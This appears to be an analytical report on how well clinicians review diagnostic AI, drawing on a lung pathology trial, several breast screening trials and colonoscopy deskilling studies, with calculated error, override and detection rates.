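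The eight pathologists' average accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. All eight improved, the less experienced by an average of 12.5 percentage points and the more experienced by 4.4. The median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Of the 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 changed from wrong to right with AI and 32 from right to wrong.

These results are strong evidence that the AI helped the pathologists, who also became more confident and agreed with one another more often. But greater agreement does not protect against error when everyone sees the same AI diagnosis. The AI diagnosis shown was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong one.

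In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Those 12 are 35% of the 34 readings in which the pathologist had been right alone and the AI was wrong.

### The same pathologists compared with the AI alone

A hospital would also need to compare the assisted pathologists with the AI alone to judge the value of the pathologists' review. The developers do not present this comparison as a result, but their tables contain the numbers for it. The software was right on 643 of the 658 cases (97.7%), while the pathologists reviewing it were right on 91.7%.

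The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AI | AI alone | AI errors corrected | Correct AI diagnoses spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer or spread from elsewhere | 79.7% | 89.3% | 97.7% | 13 of 24 | 99 of 1,008 |
| Benign or malignant, frozen section | 76.8% | 88.0% | 98.0% | 4 of 16 | 83 of 776 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous | 90.1% | 95.1% | 98.9% | 2 of 24 | 84 of 2,136 |
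| Where the cancer originated | 78.4% | 90.1% | 95.6% | 7 of 56 | 78 of 1,224 |
| All | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% | 26 of 120 | 344 of 5,144 |

The catch rate was 26 out of 120, or 21.7%, and the wrongful override rate was 344 out of 5,144, or 6.7%. Putting these into the formula for an AI with a reviewer gives

0.977 × (1 − 0.067) + 0.023 × 0.217 ≈ 0.917

which matches the observed accuracy. The ratio of the two rates was 3.2, but at this level of accuracy the pathologists needed a ratio of about 43 to improve on the software. They corrected 26 errors and introduced 344, so accepting every output would have produced 318 fewer wrong diagnoses.

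Every pathologist using AI was less accurate overall than the software alone, including the best, who reached 96.5%. That pathologist outperformed the software on frozen sections, by one case out of 99, but no other pathologist did so on any of the four tasks.

In 324 of the 344 spoiled diagnoses, the pathologist had made a mistake without AI and kept it. The AI was right in 797 readings that pathologists had got wrong alone, and they ended up with the right diagnosis in 473 of these (59%). Pathologists adopted correct advice more readily than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But when only one of them was right, it was the AI in 797 of 831 readings, so a pathologist would have needed very good evidence to justify overruling it.

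### What limits the comparison

The AI's 120 errors come from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, so a few unusual cases could have considerably changed the share of errors the pathologists caught. The AI's accuracy is less uncertain. With 15 errors in 658 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 96% to 99%, well above the pathologists' average.

The choice of cases probably favoured the AI. The developers left out cases without a definitive diagnosis, which may have been among the hardest for both people and AI. The frozen sections match a test set from the hospital where the developers had trained the AI for that task, both in number and in mix of diagnoses. The AI separated benign from malignant cases perfectly in that set (an AUC of 1.000), although the original pathologist had been uncertain about each one during surgery. At another hospital, the AI might make more mistakes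 for a reviewer to correct.

The AI's error counts for the adenocarcinoma and squamous cases also differ between studies. These cases appear to come from the same 270 patients as the developers' prospective study, where the AI made about 11 errors, judging by the published rates, compared with three in the trial. Using the higher number would lower the AI's overall accuracy to about 96.5%, which equals the best pathologist's score and is still almost five points above the pathologists' average.

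The pathologists saw only routinely stained slides, whereas the reference diagnoses could draw on special stains and other clinical evidence. The trial therefore measured how well pathologists review an AI when both have the same images. In a hospital, a pathologist who doubted the AI could order a special stain before deciding.

Six of the eight pathologists co-wrote the paper, and at least one helped design the study, although the paper describes the readers as unaware of its hypotheses. It is hard to say how this affected the results. Co-authors might have wanted the assisted readings to go well, which would have given them a reason to accept the AI's advice, but they still rejected hundreds of its correct diagnoses.

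In this trial, all 15 of the AI's errors fell among the 242 cases in which it was least confident, and none among the other 416. In the less confident group, the AI alone was right 93.8% of the time and the pathologists with AI only 87.0%, so having the same pathologists review just that group would still have lowered accuracy. Ordering special stains for those cases might have caught the errors, but more than a third of patients would have needed extra tests. The developers set the confidence groups after the trial, so any rule based on them would need testing on new cases.

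### Why review helped in screening and did harm in pathology

The break-even formula makes it possible to compare the studies, even though their tasks differ. The Strasbourg row combines AI and human first readers.

| | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London screening | 92.5% | 96.0% | 12 | 40 |
| Strasbourg second readers | 74.7% | 82.9% | 3 | 9 |
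| PulmoFoundation trial | 97.7% | 91.7% | 43 | 3 |

Human review corrected many AI errors when most of them were false alarms that a trained reader could recognise. Nearly all the women whose cases the London arbitrators reviewed were healthy, so the arbitrators were usually right to doubt a flag. They also worked in pairs and could check earlier images. Their review did harm when they overruled the AI on early cancers, where it may have detected something they could not see.

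The pathologists had no such advantages, and their own accuracy was more than 14 percentage points below the AI's. They added errors because they often trusted their own judgement on cases where it was worse than the AI's. Greater independence would probably have led to more errors. In this trial, overruling the AI less often, or requiring new evidence before overruling it, would have helped most.

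Pathologists rarely corrected the AI's mistakes when they had made the same mistakes on their own. They kept the right diagnosis in 22 of the 34 readings where the AI was wrong and they had been right alone, but reached it in only four of the 86 where both had been wrong. A reviewer's accuracy without AI on the cases it gets wrong may therefore be a better predictor than general experience of how often they will catch its errors. A hospital could measure this accuracy by asking its pathologists to read a sample of cases the AI is known to have misdiagnosed, without showing them its output.

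If a pathologist reviewing the thymic classifier's diagnoses corrected its errors and overruled its correct answers at the same rates as in the PulmoFoundation trial, accuracy would barely change, from 77.7% to about 77.3%. A general pathologist could do worse, because the eight pathologists in Guangzhou were reviewing lung cancers, which they saw regularly.

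## Prospective trials and use in screening services

The London arbitrators and the Guangzhou pathologists worked on stored cases. Other researchers have studied AI in working screening services, using mammograms from women who had just been screened. The studies differ mainly in how they changed the amount of human reading. Some added readings to check the AI's flags, while one tested leaving nearly two-thirds of mammograms unread by humans.

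### Extra readings for the cases AI flags

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in which the breast screening service in Aberdeen added AI to its existing process in 2023. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual, with arbitration where necessary, and did not see the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three arbitrators reviewed it again with the AI's marks visible. This happened for 1,345 women.

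| Time spent on the extra review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |

The reviews took about 12 hours in total, based on the midpoint of each time band, which is a short time to find 11 cancers. Arbitrators had already considered four of the 11 women during the normal process and decided not to recall them.

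GEMINI shows unusually clearly what reviewers do with false alarms. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have raised the recall rate from about 4.5% to nearly 17%, but the arbitrators prevented almost all of that increase. In 54% of the cases they dismissed, they saw no notable change since the woman's last mammogram, and in another 30% the marked area looked benign. Earlier images may also have reassured the London arbitrators studied by Warren and colleagues, who wrongly dismissed many cancers. The Aberdeen women have not yet had three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes. A review of under 30 seconds could be enough to recognise an old scar, but three of the cancers came from reviews that short.

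De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman needed no recall. At one threshold, this would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12% without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. With only 106 cancers, the true miss rate could still be nearly 3%. The result also depends on first readers working the same way when they know that no colleague will check them.

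A German screening unit also used AI for extra checks, as Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software was Transpara, which the UCLA team had also tested. Among 15,356 women, it sent the consensus meeting 861 cases that neither human reader had flagged. The meeting led to 149 recalls, and ten of those women had cancer, or about 15 recalls per cancer, compared with five in Aberdeen. The Aberdeen arbitrators were more selective, but they may also have missed more cancers.

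In the German study, Transpara missed 13 of the 115 cancers. The figures imply that an average reader working without the AI's output would have found roughly eight or nine of those 13. This overstates what readers can do, because the researchers did not count cancers that both people and the AI had missed.

Consensus readers may hold AI to a higher standard than they hold their colleagues. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, they recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Among the women they recalled, cancer was several times more common in those flagged only by the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. Recalling more of the AI's cases would probably have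 found more cancers, but how many is hard to say because the readers had presumably already picked the most suspicious ones.

### Alerts and "normal" tags in Germany

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's national screening programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that each radiologist could choose, case by case, between the usual viewing software and a version with AI. The AI version tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Its safety-net alert appeared only if the radiologist had called an examination unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

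Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). Those cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. In Aberdeen the arbitrators found one cancer for every 122 flags, largely because that AI flagged many more women. In Germany, the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, so they did not follow them automatically, but judging those rejections would require knowing how many of the women later developed cancer.

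The "normal" tags make it possible to test whether radiologists still look carefully at examinations that the AI rates as normal. The software rated every examination, but only radiologists who used the AI version could see the tags. The table compares the examinations rated as normal.

| | At least one reader used the AI version | Neither reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations rated normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
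| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists sent about the same share of these women to a consensus meeting with the tags as without them. If the tags had made radiologists careless, that share should have fallen. They found fewer cancers per 10,000 examinations with the tags, but that difference could be due to chance or to how they chose which cases to open in the AI version. In most of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI version, which would have diluted any effect of the tags.

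In the AI group, radiologists reading the examinations that the AI had rated normal found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 healthy women, or about 94 for each cancer found. The researchers modelled what would have happened if nobody had read these examinations. Compared with the control group, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. These figures leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

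Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the tags may have made radiologists faster or may have marked mammograms that would have been quick to read anyway.

PRAIM was also not randomised. Before adjustment, radiologists found about 8% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. This rose to the reported 17.6% after the researchers adjusted for who had read each case and how the AI had rated it. The adjustment seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on it.

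### One reader instead of two in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening required 44% fewer human readings than standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

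The readers could see the score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks only at the end. Hernström and colleagues describe showing the score early as a deliberate, "beneficial bias", intended to make readers recall fewer low-risk women and look harder at high-risk ones. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suspected a similar shift in operating point in their own readers.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
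|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse.

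The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm. Many probably mattered, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group. The next screening round should show how many were just found earlier.

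MASAI is the best evidence that a service can safely drop the second reader for most women if it adds AI. It is weaker evidence about what the remaining reader contributes, because the AI group differed from the control group both in having AI and in having one reader instead of two for most cases. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not support replacing radiologists, as Gommers told ecancer, but it also did not test whether replacing them would be worse.

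The readers often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall all women in the top 1.2% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Whether they were right not to recall the other 400 or so depends on how many of them had cancer.

The radiologists' behaviour may also have changed during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and trusted it more after seeing which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain the rise. If growing trust was the cause, it helped in this trial because the AI was usually useful.

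Dropping the second reader saves less than 44% of radiologists' total working time, because screen reading is only a small part of their work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts it at about 9% of the work of Norway's breast radiologists, or 6.5 full-time positions nationally. A cut the size of MASAI's would free about three of those positions.

### No reader for low-risk cases in Córdoba

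The Spanish AITIC trial tested whether AI could clear women without a human reading their images. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In the AI strategy, examinations with a low Transpara score counted as normal without a radiologist's review. Two radiologists read the others with the AI's help.

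The trial used a paired design, with researchers applying both strategies to every woman. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, all cases belonged to a single group, and BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* lists standard double reading without AI as one of the two strategies. Women whom the AI cleared therefore still had two human readers under standard care. If those readers found a cancer, the researchers could count it as a miss for the AI strategy without leaving the woman undiagnosed.

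The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls, according to the paper's abstract. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that it passed.

The AI strategy recalled none of the women whom the AI cleared, so the extra recalls must have come from the remaining third, whose mammograms radiologists read with AI support. Leaving the low-risk cases unread would only have lowered the recall rate. The failed test therefore reflects how radiologists responded to the AI's scores and marks.

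The recall increase also depended on the type of image. With ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed stable while readings fell by 65.5%.

In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Those counts imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the detection rates imply only about 30 more. The 11 may include only cancers in women whom the AI cleared, and not those that the readers in the AI strategy dismissed.

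If so, two radiologists reading roughly 20,000 low-risk examinations found 11 cancers that the AI would have missed, about one for every 1,800 women. In PRAIM, which used different software and a different threshold, radiologists found one such cancer for every 7,700 women in the AI group. Ten of the 11 cancers in Córdoba had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so a single human reader might have missed several of them too.

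The paired design shows this contribution, which MASAI could not, and it avoids chance differences between groups of women. But it cannot show which strategy leads to fewer interval cancers. Doctors treat any cancer that either strategy finds, so it can't appear later as an interval cancer. Researchers also need to follow the women up to learn how many cancers both strategies missed.

Readers also do things that these counts leave out. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were for symptoms that women had reported, information that software analysing only images would not have. AITIC excluded women with symptoms. Radiologists also notice blurred or badly positioned images. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran AITIC, say that services would need automated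 image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before they could leave examinations unread. Services would also need legal permission.

### EDITH and the missing audits

Britain's EDITH trial should provide much more evidence about the remaining readers, but not soon. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the government had planned to start in April 2025. The first site began recruiting in November 2026, and enrolment is due to continue until November 2028. The researchers will first compare detection and recalls, and will report interval cancers only after more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round.

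According to its ISRCTN entry, the trial randomly assigns each clinic to one of the three arms each day, so every centre uses all three. It also randomly assigns each centre one AI product. An AI arm must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading for the difference to count as clinically meaningful. To be non-inferior on recall, it can recall no more than two extra women per 1,000, which is a strict limit by the standards of earlier studies.

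| | Change in human readings | Extra cancers found per 1,000 | Extra recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnen and colleagues, AI as third reader | More | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| GEMINI, extra review of AI flags | 6% more | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| PRAIM, AI tags and alerts (adjusted) | None | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| MASAI, one reader for most women | 44% fewer | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| AITIC, no reader for low-risk women | 64% fewer | 1.0 | 7 |

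Only PRAIM and MASAI have estimates below EDITH's limit for recalls. The services used different software and already recalled different shares of women before using AI, so the table is not a ranking. But it shows no sign that removing more human readings leads to fewer cancers found. How readers handle the AI's flags seems to affect recalls more than how many mammograms they read.

EDITH will record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers' performance varies with their experience, the length of a batch and the time they have been working. The arm with AI as second reader could produce roughly 20,000 arbitrations if disagreements are as common as at the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements. EDITH has no AI-only arm, but the researchers will test the AI products on images from the trial towards its end. They could then compare the software's accuracy with that of people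 using it, as researchers could for pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial.

Published audits of how often staff overrule AI in routine screening appear to be rare. Denmark's capital region already uses AI routinely, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that after its introduction there, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, recalls fell by about 20% and reading workload fell by a third. These figures compare the whole service before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed to the differences. They also cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected.

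The PRAIM alert data come closest to such an audit, because the software recorded each alert and the radiologist's response during ordinary work. A service could record every AI output and response in the same way, save the reader's first opinion and link the records to cancer registries. Unless the service also followed up the women whom the AI cleared, the audit would measure only how well people remove false alarms.

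### Why the results carry over poorly to rare cancers

Even the largest of these studies included very few rare cancers. In MASAI, the only recorded angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of blood vessels, was in the control group. The researchers excluded five women with lymphoma from the analysis. The 80.5% sensitivity of AI-supported screening therefore applies to common breast cancers and does not show whether it can detect angiosarcoma.

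The software may do less well on some less common types of breast cancer. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, 12 of the 115 cancers were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks three common treatment targets, but these tumours made up four of the 13 cancers that Transpara missed. One of the four was also metaplastic, a rare form of breast cancer. The readers found all four. However, in MASAI, screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and six without, so the software may still help readers find more of them overall.

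A randomised trial like MASAI would be very slow for a rare tumour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 80.5% in the share of thymic tumours that pathologists classify correctly with AI, about the same gain as in MASAI's sensitivity, researchers would need about 600 patients in each of two groups. At the American incidence rate, a country of 60 million people would take seven to ten years to reach 1,200 cases, even if every patient took part. A paired design like AITIC's would need fewer cases, because pathologists could diagnose the same slides with and without AI.

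The workload savings would not carry over to diagnosing thymus tumours either. AI can clear more than half of screening mammograms because fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer and many of the images are easy to read. A pathologist examining a thymus tumour has no large group of easy, healthy cases to hand over to AI. The pathologist usually has to determine which tumour the patient has, and each possible diagnosis might lead to a different treatment.

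Screening services also have safeguards that a hospital may lack when it diagnoses a rare tumour. A woman wrongly recalled after screening has more tests before any treatment, while a patient given the wrong tumour subtype may go straight to the wrong treatment. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, whereas most pathologists cannot get such constant practice with thymic tumours.

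An audit of overrides would face the same shortage of cases. German radiologists responded to more than 2,000 alerts in 20 months, but a hospital with two or three thymic tumours a year would see too few classifier errors to estimate how often its pathologists catch them. Reference centres could pool records from many hospitals, provided each hospital recorded the pathologist's opinion before the AI's answer appeared.

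## Whether clinicians keep the skill to review the AI

An audit of overrides today would mostly cover clinicians who learned to diagnose before AI arrived. If they become worse at diagnosing without it, they will probably catch a smaller share of its errors. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the AI and the unaided pathologist were both wrong in 86 readings, and pathologists corrected the AI in only four of them.

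Experienced clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never develop those skills, which *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) calls never-skilling. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing the same clinicians before and after AI is introduced, but to detect never-skilling they need to compare people who trained with AI with people who trained without it.

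Most of the evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. The AI draws a box around any polyp it detects in the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

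### Four Polish centres before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used AI on randomly scheduled days, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed on AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

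The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried (Science Media Centre, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Osmani also questioned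 whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres where they were initially highest, and by about 4 and 1 points at the other two.

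Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, down from 28.4% when the same doctors worked without it a few months earlier. A randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate to about 34%. The shortfall suggests that something reduced detection in the examinations with AI too. Workload or a different mix of patients could explain it. So could less careful camera work, because the AI can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen.

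If exposure to AI does weaken unaided performance, it could also make AI look better in trials than it is. In the later examinations alone, AI seems to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but even with AI, detection was lower than in the earlier period. The same radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the Swedish MASAI trial, so exposure to AI could in principle have weakened their reading in the control group, although there is no evidence that it did.

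### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done 100 to 1,000. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of finding something after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change.

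| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 3,274 (5,013 including those with AI) |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | AI-free days, with AI on other days | After AI was gone |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor (average) | About 39 | About 134 |
| Finding counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
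| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The Norwegian doctors had much more exposure to AI, even after counting the first 100 examinations at each Polish centre, which the Polish figure excludes. Their AI phase also covered a longer period. The average gap between examinations in the first and final phases was almost ten months for the experienced doctors and 17 months for the less experienced.

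The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling among experienced doctors. Their detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2% (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A true rate between 23% and 26% after exposure would fit both studies. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each experience group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,380. Neither group reached 1,380 in any phase.

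Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors would regain their skill during a long software failure. This would be less helpful to a hospital that relies on human review, because its reviewers keep using AI, as the Polish doctors did between their AI-free days.

Other explanations could also reconcile the results. The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing. Deskilling might also mainly affect the detection of small polyps, which the Norwegian study did not count. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

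A Japanese study resembles the Polish one but lasted three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a hospital where half the endoscopy rooms had AI installed. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients. However, ordinary improvement with practice over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI, but wrongly describes the fall in Poland as concentrated among less experienced doctors.

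These studies suggest that any deskilling in colonoscopy is small, temporary or limited to some settings, but the evidence is weak. None followed a comparison group of doctors without access to AI over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians may be reallocating their skill. If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus more on getting the whole bowel lining into the camera's view. This could benefit most patients. But a doctor who gets less practice at spotting polyps may become worse at finding the ones the AI misses, and catching those is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

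### What trainees learn from AI

AI helps trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found higher adenoma detection with AI. It identifies the effect of training with AI on later unaided performance as the priority question for research.

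The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. When differences between doctors were allowed for, the odds of finding polyps were practically the same afterwards as before AI (odds ratio 1.03). *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* summarises a study by Chassagnon in which eight French radiology residents showed a similar pattern with chest X-rays. AI raised their sensitivity from 43% to 53%, but their performance returned to its original level without it.

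All of these trainees had already learned some of the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) came closer to testing never-skilling. It compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

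This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the study had only six doctors, and they were not randomly assigned to their training. The stated confidence interval treats the 6,000 examinations as independent, which ignores most of the variation between doctors. Among the less experienced Norwegians, initial polyp detection rates ranged from 22% to 46%. With that much variation, two groups of three doctors could easily differ by five percentage points regardless of their training.

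Breast imaging has even less evidence on how trainees perform alone after using AI. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents in Romania to rate 223 breasts from mammograms and tomosynthesis. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with the AI's output and their own earlier answers. They changed their rating in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings, their confidence in 19.2%, and one or the other in 24.3%.

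Of the 216 changed ratings, 131 moved closer to the consensus of two experts and 80 moved further away. The residents rated as suspicious 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, up from 72%. But exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, while the share of readings in which residents felt confident rose from 70% to 81%. The study had no second reading without AI, so some of these changes may have come from seeing the images again.

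The residents' reasons are more informative about learning. In 79 of the changed ratings, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. A resident who then examines the area might recognise a similar finding next time. In another 70, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement, which probably teaches them less. They also gave trust as the reason for 83% of the readings in which only their confidence changed. The study did not include a third session without AI, which could have shown whether they had learned anything.

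How teachers use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a controlled study of breast ultrasound training in which residents who learned with AI scored an average of 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The study included only 12 residents. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School told Cottingham that students should show they can reason independently before using AI in the clinic, then practise finding and correcting its errors. That order seems sensible, but Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence on never-skilling in clinical trainees is still lacking.

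### Rare cancers

Most pathologists have little skill in diagnosing thymic tumours because they see so few. A pathologist in a hospital that sees two or three a year could encounter 20 to 30 in a decade. If the classifier names each tumour before the pathologist has tried to, it takes away some of those few opportunities to learn. A screening radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year could give up some unaided practice with much less harm to their skill.

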